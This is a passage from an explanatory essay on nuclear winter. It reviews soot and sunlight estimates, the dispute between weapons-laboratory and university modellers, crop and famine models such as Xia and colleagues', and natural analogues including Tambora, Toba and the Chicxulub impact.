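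Across that range, sunlight at the surface falls by 20 to 35%, the world cools by 2 to 5°C, and precipitation drops by 15 to 30%. The cold is deepest about three years after the war, stays near that level for about four years, and takes more than a decade to pass. For comparison, the height of the last ice age was about 3 to 8°C colder than preindustrial times. In the middle case, many parts of North America and Europe cool by more than 10°C, and rain almost stops in parts of India and central China. If the soot estimate is right, a war between two countries with a small share of the world's nuclear weapons could damage harvests on every continent.

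### Why darkness does not grow in step with soot

Each extra teragram of soot blocks less light than the one before, because soot already in the air has absorbed some of the light that it would have caught. The share of direct sunlight that gets through a layer of soot is roughly

*e*^(−*km*),

where *m* is the mass of soot above each square metre of ground and *k* measures how well the soot absorbs light. In Coupe and colleagues' simulation, *k* is about 5.5 square metres per gram. The table applies this formula to soot spread evenly over the Earth, and adds the losses of light that Toon and colleagues report from full climate models.

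| Soot | Light lost if loss grew in proportion to soot | Light lost by the formula | Light lost in climate models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 Tg | 16% | 16% | about 20% |
| 37 Tg | 36% | 33% | about 40% |
| 150 Tg | 148% | 80% | about 75% at its peak |

The formula is crude because it ignores the angle of the sun and any soot that falls out early, but its results are close to those of the full models. Increasing the soot from 16 to 150 Tg, more than ninefold, increases the loss of light less than fourfold. Each ton of soot therefore blocks more light in a small war than in a large one, and halving the soot from a large war would reduce the loss of light by less than half.

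By the formula, 150 Tg of soot leaves 20% of the light, and another 150 Tg would leave just 4%. Because the second 150 Tg blocks only 16 percentage points more, people sometimes conclude that the effect levels off. That is misleading for anything that needs light to live, since it would get only a fifth as much as before. In the sea, photosynthesis largely stops at the depth where 1% of the surface light remains. Darkening the whole surface of the Earth that much would take about 430 Tg, nearly three times as much soot as the war simulated by Coupe and colleagues produces. The true figure is probably higher, since denser soot clumps together and falls sooner. Coupe and colleagues note that light did fall well below 1% after the asteroid impact that killed the dinosaurs, which put about 15,000 Tg of soot into the upper atmosphere, according to Toon and colleagues.

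### Would the soot get high enough?

In *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange*, Reisner, D'Angelo and colleagues (2018) at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, challenged earlier estimates of how much soot would reach the stratosphere. They took an older scenario in which India and Pakistan explode fifty 15-kiloton weapons each. They first put 5 Tg of soot straight into the upper troposphere, as earlier modellers had done, and found much the same effect on the climate. Then they simulated the fires. These made about 3.7 Tg of soot, but nearly all of it stayed below about 12 km, where rain soon removed it. The cooling was much weaker than in earlier studies, and none of the simulations produced a nuclear winter.

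The two sides get similar results when they start with the same soot at the same height. They disagree about where the soot comes from and what kind of fire a bombed city would have, as Hess (2020) explains in *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan*.

The Los Alamos team modelled a fire in a suburb about 8 km from the centre of Atlanta, with roughly 10 kg of fuel per square metre. Toon and colleagues object that even the most sparsely populated urban target in their scenario has about ten times as much. Estimates for wartime Hamburg range from 120 to 470 kg per square metre.

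The low fuel load affects how high the soot rises more than how much soot there is. Reisner and colleagues assumed that all the carbon in the burning fuel became soot, while Toon and colleagues assume that the soot weighs 2% as much as the fuel. At 2%, a hundred Hiroshima-sized fires with so little fuel would make only about a quarter of a teragram of soot, so the Los Alamos figure is high. But a fire with a tenth of the fuel gives off about a tenth of the heat, so its smoke doesn't rise as high.

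Robock, Toon and Bardeen objected in 2019 that the Los Alamos study used too little fuel and too much wind, left out the heat released by condensing water, and ran its simulation for too short a time, only 40 minutes. The Los Alamos team answered in *Reply to Comment by Robock et al* (2019). They ran further simulations with a range of fuel loads, and put their wind at 2.4 metres per second near the ground, which is slow enough for a firestorm. They agreed that condensation needed more research, but defended the short simulation, arguing that most of the soot able to reach the upper atmosphere leaves the fire early. They accepted that no firestorm had formed in the original study, but said one was unlikely in the dense centres of Indian and Pakistani cities, where most buildings are concrete.

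The defence of the 40 minutes is hard to reconcile with Hiroshima, where the fire took two or three hours to reach full strength. The point about concrete is stronger. Toon and colleagues cite a survey that found about as much fuel in Indian offices as in British ones, but furniture inside a collapsed concrete building may not burn the way a wooden house does. Hiroshima was largely a wooden city, and no nuclear weapon has exploded over a modern one.

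A team from Lawrence Livermore, another American weapons laboratory, then simulated the same hundred explosions with different amounts of fuel. *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (Wagman and colleagues, 2020) used one model for the smoke plumes and another for the climate. It assumed, as a worst case, that every explosion started a fire like Hiroshima's, on flat ground with evenly spread fuel. With 10 kg of fuel per square metre, rain quickly removed the soot and the world's climate hardly changed. According to ZME Science, a news site, the team found that fires in dense cities would cool the world by 1 to 1.5°C, with about three times the effect of the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo.

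Wagman and colleagues included moisture in their simulated plumes, unlike Reisner and colleagues. Tarshish and Romps (2022) concluded that a firestorm's smoke needs the heat from condensing water to reach the stratosphere. Simulations in dry air will therefore tend to underestimate how high soot rises. But a wetter cloud may also rain out more soot, so the net effect of moisture is uncertain.

Given these results, the two sides disagree less than their headline conclusions suggest. Fires in suburbs with little fuel probably wouldn't change the climate much, but fierce fires in crowded city centres probably would. It is still uncertain how many real cities fall into each group. All these fire simulations used 15-kiloton explosions, so they are a poor guide to the much wider fires that larger American and Russian warheads could start.

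### Charges of bias and pessimism

In *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (2025), Ross, a doctoral candidate in history at Georgetown University, argues that scientists' employers help explain how much cooling they predict. He finds that since the 1980s, researchers at universities and civilian agencies have generally predicted severe cooling, while scientists at the weapons laboratories have generally played it down. The laboratories have a stake in the answer because, if smoke from a successful first strike would starve the attacker too, a first strike and some of the weapons built for it make little sense. Ross also complains that the laboratories, which have far more money and computing power, don't work with the university researchers. Outside researchers cannot easily get the Los Alamos code and data to repeat the calculation.

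Ross acknowledges that neither side has been politically neutral and that criticism from the laboratories can be sound. Coupe and colleagues, for instance, end their paper by calling for nuclear disarmament. The Livermore results also don't fit a simple pattern of political bias, since a weapons laboratory found that dense cities could burn fiercely enough to cool the world. A simulation's funding is a reason to check its assumptions, but it isn't evidence of how much fuel a city such as Lahore contains.

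Critics say the university researchers' assumptions are too pessimistic, and some are. Toon and colleagues assume that a firestorm burns all the available fuel, which they call an upper limit. They estimate that rubble might bury 20% or more of the fuel, but leave this out for lack of data. They also count only the black carbon in smoke and, like Coupe and colleagues, leave out the organic compounds. An earlier study that included these compounds found that smoke particles grew faster and fell sooner.

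Some assumptions lower the smoke estimates. The 180 Tg estimate used 100-kiloton warheads, although the average American or Russian warhead is larger, and Toon and colleagues left out fires at military sites in the countryside. On balance, though, 150 Tg is better read as the smoke a very bad nuclear war might produce than as the amount to expect from a typical one.

### The National Academies study

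The United States Congress asked for an independent review, and the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine published it on 25 June 2025. The committee behind the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) set out four wars for future researchers to model:

- 2,000 warheads between major powers
- 400 warheads in a more limited exchange
- 150 warheads between regional powers
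- a single explosion

Its members ran no simulations of their own and did not estimate how much any of the four would cool the Earth. They also excluded radioactive fallout from the study, as Congress had specified.

The largest of these wars is much smaller than the one behind the 150 Tg figure. The committee thinks countries would use about half of their stockpiles, partly to keep some weapons in reserve against other enemies, and it wants modellers to include a realistic share of targets outside cities. If 4,400 warheads produce 150 Tg of soot and soot grows in proportion to the number of warheads, 2,000 would produce about 70 Tg. By the formula above, that would still block about half of the sunlight. The actual amount of soot would depend on the size of the weapons and how many hit cities.

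The committee considers climate models fairly reliable. It is much less confident about how countries would use their weapons, how cities would burn, and how ecosystems and societies would respond. The specific unknowns include the amount of fuel in cities, the make-up of the smoke, the height of the plumes and the share of soot that rain removes. Uncertainty accumulates because each step starts from the uncertain result of the one before.

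Errors in the soot estimate multiply. If the burned area, the fuel per unit area, the soot from each tonne of fuel and the share of soot that gets above the rain were all half of what modellers assume, the total would be a sixteenth of the estimate, or about 9 Tg instead of 150 Tg. Errors rarely all go the same way, and some could make the total larger. Still, a person could accept all the physics and reasonably remain unsure whether a particular war would bring mild cooling or years of frost.

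To narrow the range, the committee recommends that several teams simulate the same wars with different models and compare the results, as climate scientists already do for global warming. Canadian researchers have since tested relatively small amounts of soot in a climate model that nobody had used for this purpose before. According to CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), the announcement of an October lecture by Toon at Stanford University, no US federal agency has developed a research programme. Nobody has measured how much of the smoke from burning buildings is soot.

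### The United Nations panel

The United Nations is preparing its own assessment of the effects of nuclear war, its first since 1988. The General Assembly voted for it in December 2024. China was the only nuclear-armed country to vote in favour, according to Ross, and the United States abstained. An independent scientific panel is to examine the physical and social effects of a nuclear war, from local to global scale, and is due to report in 2027. The panel was still at work in November 2026, according to *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026), the introduction to a collection of papers from Pugwash, an organisation of scientists concerned with nuclear weapons.

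## How many people would a nuclear winter starve?

Hunger would kill far more people in a nuclear winter than the explosions would, many of them in countries that were not bombed. In the best-known estimate, which ÓhÉigeartaigh cites, Xia and colleagues (2022) find that more than 2 billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia. Both figures assume that a given amount of soot reaches the stratosphere, so any doubt about that amount applies to them too. They also depend on assumptions about trade, farming and sharing, some of which raise the death toll and some of which lower it.

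### How cold, dim light and drought cut a harvest

A crop needs a certain amount of warmth to grow from seed to ripe grain, which agronomists measure in degree-days. For each day, they take the average temperature and subtract the temperature below which the plant hardly grows, then add up the results. Suppose a maize variety stops growing at 8°C and needs 1,440 degree-days.

| Average temperature in the season | Degree-days gained per day | Days to ripen |
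|---|---|---|
| 20°C | 12 | 120 |
| 16°C | 8 | 180 |
| 12°C | 4 | 360 |
| 8°C | 0 | never |

If the frost-free season lasts 150 days, 4°C of cooling is enough to lose this crop entirely. In a tropical lowland at 27°C, the same variety would ripen in 76 days, or in 96 days after 4°C of cooling, so the farmer would still get a harvest about three weeks late.

Crops that ripen slowly are also more exposed to frost because they are still in the field when autumn comes. One freezing night can kill maize, rice or soybeans. Winter wheat survives hard frost as a seedling but loses most of that tolerance by the time it flowers. With 150 Tg of soot, Iowa would have frost almost every night, which would rule out maize there no matter how much light got through.

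Dim light gives a plant less energy to make sugar and can also do lasting damage. *Photosynthetic base of reduced grain yield by shading stress* describes an experiment with two Chinese wheat varieties shaded early in their reproductive stage. They yielded less, mainly because they set fewer grains. Under deeper or longer shade, the leaves lost chlorophyll and their photosynthetic system began to fail, especially in the less shade-tolerant variety. Leaves do use scattered light more efficiently than direct sun, which gives haze one small advantage.

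Rain declines because a cooler ocean evaporates less water and the monsoons weaken. Jägermeyr, Robock and colleagues (2020), in *A regional nuclear conflict would compromise global food security*, separated these effects for maize after a war that put 5 Tg of soot into the stratosphere. They changed one part of the weather at a time in five crop models and averaged the results over the first five years. Cooling alone cut world maize production by 5.0%, weaker sunlight by 3.7%, changes in rainfall by 2.5%, and less infrared radiation from the sky by 0.9%. Changing all four together cut it by 12.1%, the sum of the separate losses.

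Crop yields fall most at high latitudes because these regions cool more and are already closer to being too cold for crops. North of 30°N, where most of the United States, Europe and China lie, temperatures fall by more than 3°C and yields by more than 30% in the hardest-hit areas. Some crop models show small gains in the tropics, though others don't.

### A small war between India and Pakistan

The 5 Tg war is the best-studied case. Jägermeyr and colleagues modelled it with six crop models. In their simulations, world production of maize, wheat, rice and soybeans fell by an average of 11% over five years, and by 12% in the fourth and worst year. Soybean production fell by 17%, maize by 13%, wheat by 11% and rice by only 3%, since most rice grows between 30°N and 30°S. Russia's maize production fell by 48%. The models' estimates were close for maize and soybeans, but for wheat in its worst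 year they ranged from a 3% to a 30% loss.

These figures leave out India and Pakistan themselves. If neither country harvested anything, the world's loss would rise from 11% to 19%.

The researchers then simulated the trade in maize and wheat. Each country first drew on its stocks, then adjusted its trade, and finally ate less. Stocks covered most of the first year's shortfall. By the fourth year they had shrunk from 20% of annual use to 0.4%, and 1.3 billion people lived in countries whose supply of maize and wheat had dropped by more than a fifth. The United States, Brazil and Argentina lost less than 3% because they kept grain they would normally have exported. Somalia, where temperatures barely fell, lost 92% of its wheat.

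### From soot to deaths in six wars

Xia and colleagues extended the calculation to larger wars and more kinds of food. They fed the weather from one climate model into a crop model for maize, rice, soybeans and spring wheat, and assumed that all other crops declined by the average of these four. They used another model to estimate the catch at sea from water temperature, plankton growth and the costs and earnings of fishing. In their calculation, livestock shrank in proportion to its feed, which comes about equally from pasture and crops.

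Fish made little difference because wild sea fish supply only about 0.5% of the world's calories. Plankton growth fell by 37% in the worst case, much less than crops did. Crop calories fell by 7% over the first five years in the mildest case, by up to 50% with 47 Tg of soot, and by about 90% in the third and fourth years with 150 Tg.

To get from calories to deaths, the researchers assumed that people eat all stored food in the first year and live on new production in the second. No food crosses a border. Each country gives 1,911 kcal a day, enough for an underweight person to keep working, to as many people as it can. Everyone else gets nothing and dies by the end of the second year. If a country of 100 million people produced an average of 500 kcal per person, for example, it would feed

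100 million × 500 / 1,911 ≈ 26 million people,

and the other 74 million would die.

The table gives the results if people eat half of the grain now fed to animals. The first five wars are between India and Pakistan. In the sixth, weapons also hit China, Japan, France, Germany and the United Kingdom.

| Soot | Weapons | Killed directly | Change in world food supply, year 2 | Without food at end of year 2 | Share of world population |
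|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 Tg | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 million | +14% | 255 million | 4% |
| 16 Tg | 250 of 15 kilotons | 52 million | −6% | 926 million | 14% |
| 27 Tg | 250 of 50 kilotons | 97 million | −17% | 1.4 billion | 21% |
| 37 Tg | 250 of 100 kilotons | 127 million | −28% | 2.1 billion | 31% |
| 47 Tg | 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 million | −37% | 2.5 billion | 37% |
| 150 Tg | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 million | −77% | 5.3 billion | 80% |

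The figure of 2 billion deaths therefore applies to the two largest India–Pakistan war scenarios. A war with the same number of weapons but Hiroshima-sized explosions would starve fewer than half as many people.

In the 150 Tg case, the United States, Russia, China and France each lose about 99% of their food. In most countries, fewer than a quarter of the people survive. Australia is the clearest exception. Wheat would supply almost half of its calories once trade stopped, and the simulated wheat grows about as well as before or better, because much of the country is normally too warm for it. New Zealand also suffers less than most. India loses 65% of its food, but the rest would still feed several hundred million people under the model's rule.

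Australia's good result is partly due to the method. The crop model simulates only spring wheat, so the result depends on how that one crop responds to the cold. Xia and colleagues also expect many refugees to arrive in Australia from hungrier countries.

### Trade, adaptation and sharing

Trade matters most in the smallest war. In the 5 Tg case, people eat half of the grain normally fed to animals, so the world has 14% more food for people than before. Yet 255 million starve because they live in countries that import their food. Stopping trade without any war would leave about 5% of the world's people, or some 350 million, without food. Jägermeyr and colleagues' slower decline in trade is more plausible for a war of this size, so the 255 million is probably too high.

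Many of the deaths in the larger India–Pakistan wars also come from how people distribute food. Xia and colleagues calculate that if people ate all the feed grain, wasted no food at home and shared it equally across the world, there would be enough for everyone even with 47 Tg of soot. That is unlikely, since people go hungry even in normal years.

At 150 Tg, sharing helps much less. People ate about 2,300 kcal a day in 2010 after household waste, and 23% of that is roughly 530 kcal. Sharing this perfectly across the world would keep about 1.9 billion people alive at 1,911 kcal each, compared with 1.4 billion in the model. The end of trade accounts for perhaps half a billion of the 5.3 billion deaths. Eating all the food households now throw away would save another 260 million people.

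The assumption that farmers hardly adapt also makes the death toll too high. In the model, they keep planting the same crops in the same fields through years of frost, whereas real farmers would try something else after the first failure. *Strategic crop relocation could substantially mitigate nuclear winter yield losses* (Blouin, Rivers and colleagues, 2025) estimates that moving crops to places that suit them could roughly double food production in the worst years of a severe nuclear winter. The move would need seed and planning, and Xia and colleagues doubt that it could happen in time for the second year.

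By contrast, assuming perfect rationing within each country makes the estimate of deaths too low. In a country with enough food for a quarter of its people, giving exactly enough to that quarter and nothing to the rest saves the most lives. Equal sharing would leave everyone with less than the body uses at rest, so much of the food would go to people who later died anyway. Real countries would do neither, but any departure from perfect rationing would waste food. The allowance of 1,911 kcal is also a little below the 2,100 kcal that García Martínez and colleagues use. At 2,100 kcal, the food would feed 9% fewer people.

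Several other assumptions matter as well:

| Assumption | Effect on the estimated death toll |
|---|---|
| People finish all stored food in the first year, without rationing it | Too high |
| Nobody makes food in factories or greenhouses | Too high |
| Farms have as much fuel, fertiliser and irrigation water as now | Too low |
| Sudden killing frosts, ultraviolet light, fallout and the loss of pollinating insects do no harm | Too low |
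| Winter wheat does no worse than spring wheat | Too low |

It is hard to tell whether the total is too high or too low. For the small wars it is probably too high, because the assumption about trade likely has the largest effect. For the largest war it could be too low, because the loss of fuel and fertiliser could outweigh everything farmers did to adapt. Xia and colleagues also ran each war above 5 Tg only once, with one climate model and one crop model. Only the 5 Tg war allows a comparison, and their crop model gave a smaller loss for it than the average of the six models that Jägermeyr and colleagues used.

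### Other tests of the worst case

A different crop model produced similar results for maize. *Adapting agriculture to climate catastrophes* (Shi et al., 2025) found that the world's annual maize production would fall by 7% after a 5 Tg war and by 80% after a 150 Tg war, and would take 7 to 12 years to recover. Switching to faster-ripening varieties while it was cold would raise production over the recovery by 10%, though farmers might not be able to get the seed. Shi chose maize to represent farming as a whole, according to PreventionWeb, a news site on disaster risk, but hardier crops such as potatoes might do better.

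Shi and colleagues also included damage from ultraviolet light, which peaks six to eight years after the war and reduces the maize crop by up to another 7%. The damage peaks late because the soot at first blocks the extra ultraviolet light that the damaged ozone layer lets through. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (Xu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) cites a simulation of the 150 Tg war in which the world loses up to 75% of its ozone. As the soot thins, the ultraviolet index in the tropics passes 35, on a scale where anything above 11 is extreme.

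Ultraviolet light would kill few people directly. Xu and colleagues estimate up to 75,000 extra skin cancer deaths over a century after a 5 Tg war, and fewer skin cancer deaths than normal after a 150 Tg war, because the soot would block so much sunlight early on. They still consider the effects on crops and farm animals unmeasured, so Shi and colleagues' 7% is best treated as a first estimate.

Traditional varieties might seem a better hope than modern ones, since farmers have bred them for every kind of climate. McLaughlin, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Maladaptation in cereal crop landraces following a soot-producing climate catastrophe*, simulated 6,384 of these varieties, known as landraces, in the places they come from. In the second year after a 150 Tg war, the share that failed to ripen was:

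- 90% for barley
- 62% and 51% for the two main types of rice
- 54% for maize
- 33% for sorghum

Barley did worst despite being hardy, because so much of it grows in the north. The simulation gave every landrace of a crop the same growth traits. A few hardy landraces might therefore ripen in places where the simulation shows the crop failing, though they may still yield very little.

McLaughlin and colleagues then used the plants' genes to look for replacements better suited to the places where crops could still ripen. The best match was often between 1,000 and 10,000 km away and in another country, a serious obstacle if trade has stopped. The method also predicts harvests poorly. When the researchers checked it against maize trials in Mexico, plants grew better where their genes suited the site, but the match explained only about 3% of the variation in cob weight.

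A more basic weakness of all these crop models is that they were built and tested for normal or warmer weather, and nobody had checked them against real plants in the cold and dim light of a nuclear winter. *Crop yields under simulated nuclear winter* (Blouin, Abrams and colleagues, 2026) reports the first such trial with staple crops. Researchers from Penn State University and ALLFED, a group that studies how to feed people after global disasters, grew wheat, canola and potatoes in chambers that copied the light and temperature of an extreme nuclear winter.

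All three crops produced usable harvests in the chamber set up as a tropical site, which was kept at 18 to 20°C with about a tenth of the light of full midday sun. Wheat yielded 2.1 to 2.3 tonnes per hectare, about 60% of today's world average. Canola and potatoes seemed to do about as well as usual, though each result came from a single pot.

In the temperate chamber, the wheat stems collapsed under their own weight, a problem that crop models leave out. The researchers picked 0.6 to 2.8 tonnes of grain per hectare by hand, but a combine harvester would recover much less from a flattened field. Wheat in a brighter control chamber stayed upright, which suggests that the dim light caused the collapse. Canola stayed upright in both chambers.

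The trial was tiny, with three pots of wheat for each level of watering in the tropical chamber, and the potted plants weren't exposed to storms, pests or sudden frosts. Still, it suggests that the models overestimate wheat harvests in places like Europe. The tropical result matters more for human survival, because it shows staple crops ripening in about as little light as anyone expects from a nuclear war.

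### How far this is from extinction

In the worst case modelled by Xia and colleagues, 1.4 billion people still have food at the end of the second year. If everyone killed by the explosions were among them, about a billion would remain, but most of the bombs fall on countries where nearly everyone starves anyway, so the total would be higher. Subtracting the study's 5 billion deaths from today's population of 8 billion gives too many survivors, because the study used the 2010 population of about 6.7 billion.

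Crops reach their lowest point in the third or fourth year, so the number of people with food could fall further after the second year before it recovers. But even a tenth of today's cereal harvest, eaten directly, has enough calories for about 1.4 billion people. Many people would live far from the grain, so fewer would be fed, probably hundreds of millions.

The models would have to be enormously wrong for this to become extinction. If they overstated the food supply by a factor of ten, 140 million people would still be alive, and if by a factor of a thousand, 1.4 million would. No single omission would cause an error anywhere near that large. The danger is that several omissions would affect the same people at once.

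Disease is the most certain of these. *Coupling between death spikes and birth troughs. Part 1* (2018) describes Finland's famine after the cold spring of 1867, when the average temperature in May was about 8°C below normal. About 80,000 more people died than usual, out of a population of 1.7 million. Officials recorded only 2,350 deaths from hunger and attributed most of the others to fevers, tuberculosis, dysentery, smallpox and whooping cough. After a nuclear war, disease would mostly kill people already included in the models' death tolls, but it would also spread to people who had enough to eat.

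Survivors might also eat their seed or lose a harvest to raiders, and those who kept both might have no diesel, fertiliser or spare parts. In the models, the 1.4 billion people with food go on farming much as they do now, which is doubtful if most governments have collapsed. Losses like these could plausibly reduce a billion survivors to a small fraction of that number.

To kill everyone, they would have to do so in Australia, New Zealand and the rural tropics at the same time, although these places have different crops, diseases and enemies. Conditions would also improve for anyone who survived the first few years. Shi and colleagues estimate that maize harvests would return to normal within about 12 years, improving for most of that time.

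## Have eruptions or asteroid impacts ever come close to starving humanity to extinction?

As far as anyone can tell, no eruption or asteroid impact has come close to starving humanity to extinction. Some have blocked enough sunlight to give a rough check on models of nuclear winter, which nobody can test directly. The eruption of Toba, in Indonesia, about 74,000 years ago is the usual example of a near miss, but most of the evidence for that no longer holds up. An asteroid impact 66 million years ago probably did stop plant growth worldwide, long before there were people.

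### Tambora

Tambora, on the Indonesian island of Sumbawa, erupted in April 1815. *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse* gives it a magnitude of 6.9, on a scale where each step means ten times as much erupted material. Ash buried the fields on Sumbawa and nearby islands, and tens of thousands of people died there, mostly of hunger and disease. Sulphur gas from the eruption formed a haze of sulphate droplets that spread around the world and cooled it by about half a degree.

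Some places cooled much more than that small average. In 1816, the "year without a summer", frost and cold rain ruined harvests in New England and western Europe. Grain prices rose sharply, and in Ireland hunger and typhus killed many people. Still, the world's population, then about 1 billion, kept growing. Eruptions of this size happen every few hundred years on average, according to *Four Global Catastrophic Risks*, so the modern food system will probably face one eventually.

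### Toba

Toba erupted roughly a hundred times as much rock as Tambora. In the 1990s, some researchers linked the eruption to genetic signs that the human population had once been small. They proposed that it caused a six-year volcanic winter and cut the effective population, roughly the number of people having children, to fewer than 10,000. According to *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks* (Baum, 2022), some later climate modelling seemed consistent with this, showing global cooling of 8 to 17°C.

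Those models depended on a guess about how much sulphur Toba released. Sulphur makes the haze that lasts, while most ash falls out of the air within days, so the amount of rock erupted matters little. Park, Lane and colleagues (2026), in *Sub-annual resolution evidence for limited impact of the 74-ka Toba eruption*, report estimates of Toba's sulphur ranging from 100 to 9,000 million tonnes. They cite about 200 million tonnes as the current estimate from polar ice, though nobody has found Toba's ash in the ice layer to confirm the match. Yost and colleagues (2018), in *Subdecadal phytolith and charcoal records from Lake Malawi, East Africa*, estimate only 25 to 50 million tonnes of sulphur (50 to 100 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide), which is similar to Tambora. Most climate models had assumed ten to a hundred times more.

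Yost and colleagues also looked for signs of a volcanic winter in mud from the bottom of Lake Malawi. They counted charcoal and microscopic plant remains in slices that each covered eight or nine years. Lowland trees and cool-climate grasses stayed within their normal range. Charcoal and dry-climate grasses increased just after the eruption, which suggests drought and some vegetation dying in the mountains. But because each slice combines several years, it could obscure a short, severe cold spell.

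Park and colleagues found a more detailed record in Lake Chala, on the border of Kenya and Tanzania. A dark layer of sediment forms there each rainy season and a pale one each dry season, when wind and cool air stir the water and feed a bloom of algae. Just above Toba's ash is an unusually thick pale layer followed by a thin dark one, so there was a cool, windy dry season and then poor rains. Conditions returned to normal within about 18 months. Cooling of more than 2°C would have mixed the lake to the bottom and left a different kind of sediment. From the size of the disturbance, Park and colleagues estimate that the cooling was no more than 1°C, and probably no more than about 0.5°C.

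Both lakes are in tropical Africa, where a volcanic winter would be mildest. Park and colleagues find that Toba erupted in the northern winter, which would have sent more of the haze north and chilled the northern continents more. The evidence from outside Africa is mixed. Clarkson, Harris and colleagues (2020), in *Human occupation of northern India spans the Toba super-eruption ~74,000 years ago*, found that people lived there before and after the eruption. In southeastern Arabia, archaeologists have found no sign of people between about 80,000 and 60,000 years ago, and *Evidence from Buhais Rockshelter for human settlement in Arabia* suggests Toba as one possible cause. A haze that lasted a few years can't easily explain a gap of 20,000 years, and the climate was also turning colder and drier at the time.

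The genetic argument has weakened too. Yost and colleagues reviewed recent studies and found no support for a population crash around the time of Toba. Most other great apes show no crash then either, with the possible exceptions of eastern chimpanzees and Sumatran orangutans. But if Toba's effects were mild, humanity's survival is poor evidence that people could live through a severe volcanic winter.

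A later eruption near Naples, about 40,000 years ago, may be a better test. According to *Reconstructing the plinian and co-ignimbrite sources of large volcanic eruptions*, it probably cooled eastern Europe by 6 to 9°C and the world by 1 to 2°C, without much large-scale effect on Europe's human population. Those people were hunter-gatherers, so they didn't depend on crops.

### Why volcanic haze clears sooner than soot

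A volcanic sulphate cloud shrinks to about 37% of its starting size in roughly a year. In Coupe and colleagues' simulation of a nuclear war, soot took 3.5 years to shrink that much. A sulphate cloud would be down to about 3% by then.

Soot stays in the stratosphere longer than sulphate droplets because sunlight heats it and lifts it higher. The droplets mostly scatter light, so they warm the air much less, stay lower and fall out sooner. Much of the light they scatter still reaches the ground. In very large eruptions, the extra sulphur also makes the droplets bigger. Bigger droplets fall faster and block less light for their weight, so ten times the sulphur produces less than ten times the cooling.

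Past eruptions are a fair guide to how people cope with one or two ruined harvests, but not to how they would cope with a nuclear winter, in which the cold could last for most of a decade.

### The impact that killed the dinosaurs

The closest natural match for a very large nuclear winter is the aftermath of the Chicxulub impact. An asteroid about 10 km wide hit what is now Mexico, and about three-quarters of all species died out. Falling droplets of rock probably heated the sky enough to set forests alight, and a layer of soot from that time covers the world. *Climate change from soot injections at the Cretaceous-Paleogene boundary*, a study from the American atmospheric research centre NCAR, puts the layer's fine soot at 15,000 Tg, a hundred times as much as in the worst nuclear war that Coupe and colleagues simulated. Burning every plant on Earth would produce a similar amount of soot.

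| Event | Main material in the air | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Toba | about 200 Tg of sulphur | about 0.5°C colder in East Africa, for less than two years |
| Worst-case nuclear war | 150 Tg of soot | about a third of normal sunlight; world 9–10°C colder |
| Chicxulub | 15,000 Tg of soot, some 67,000 Tg of sulphur, and fine rock dust | under 1% of normal sunlight for one to two years; land up to 28°C colder |

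The sulphur figure comes from *Reduced contribution of sulfur to the mass extinction*, which bases its estimate on rocks at the crater and elsewhere. The figure is about a fifth of earlier estimates and could be off by more than half in either direction.

Bardeen, Garcia and colleagues (2017), in *On transient climate change at the Cretaceous−Paleogene boundary*, simulated the effects of 15,000 Tg of soot. In their simulation, photosynthesis was impossible for more than a year and weak for up to two. Middle latitudes stayed below freezing for three to four years, though coasts and parts of the tropics did not freeze. The soot cleared abruptly about five years after the impact, when the upper air cooled and its water vapour condensed and washed out all that remained. Strong ultraviolet light then reached the ground for about a year because the heat had destroyed the ozone layer. There was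 a hundred times as much soot as in the war that Coupe and colleagues simulated, and it made the world far darker, but not for longer, since sunlight took about ten years to return to normal after that war.

Researchers disagree about what blocked the light. In *Causes and climatic consequences of the impact winter at the Cretaceous-Paleogene boundary* (2020), Tabor and colleagues found that only soot could make it dark enough to stop photosynthesis. In *Chicxulub impact winter sustained by fine silicate dust* (2023), Senel, Kaskes and colleagues measured dust grains from a site in North Dakota and found them finer than earlier models had assumed. In their simulations, dust that fine stayed in the atmosphere for 15 years and stopped photosynthesis for almost two years.

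*Global climate change driven by soot at the K-Pg boundary* (Kaiho, Oshima and colleagues, 2016) argues for a milder event, in which soot from oil-rich rock at the impact site chilled high latitudes and dried out low ones. A follow-up paper, *Site of asteroid impact changed the history of life on Earth*, concludes that an impact in most other places would not have caused a mass extinction. It assumes that wildfire soot doesn't reach the stratosphere. That assumption is too strong, because smoke from the 2017 fires in British Columbia did. But if Kaiho and colleagues are right about how dark it got, we can learn less from Chicxulub about a world without photosynthesis than the other models suggest.

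The pattern of survival fits a long interruption in the food supply. The species that did best could wait it out as seeds or cysts or in burrows, or could eat many different foods, according to the Royal Observatory of Belgium's *Dust played a major role in dinosaur demise*. Animals that fed on dead matter in mud still had food while nothing grew. According to *Darkness, not cold, likely responsible for dinosaur-killing extinction* (2020), a news report on Tabor's work, polar coasts may have been refuges because the sea there cooled little more than in a normal year and the wildlife was used to dark winters.

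### Would people survive a repeat?

In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord says that people might survive another 10 km asteroid but that the risk of extinction would be high. ÓhÉigeartaigh contrasts this view with that of Salotti, who expects in *Humanity extinction by asteroid impact* (2022) that some safe places would remain. Salotti sets the threshold for extinction at an asteroid about 100 km wide. At the same speed and density, it would carry a thousand times the energy of a 10 km one, enough to boil the top 200 metres of the oceans.

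The two disagree less than they seem to. Salotti chose 100 km because an asteroid that wide would leave nowhere to survive, even under the sea. A smaller one could still kill everyone if the people in refuges starved. He cites other studies to support the claim that refuges would exist after a 10 km asteroid hit, but he doesn't work out what people there would eat. Bardeen and colleagues expected refuges to be very limited.

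Stored food is the best reason to think people would do better than most large animals. On the figures used earlier, the world's grain stocks of 980 million tonnes could feed about 900 million people for five years if nobody else ate any. If fire, floods and fighting destroyed 99% of the grain, the rest could still feed 9 million. Those people would need shelter from the initial heat, then water, warmth and protection from everyone else, and afterwards enough seed to start farming again. It seems more likely than not that at least one group would manage this, but nobody has modelled it in detail.

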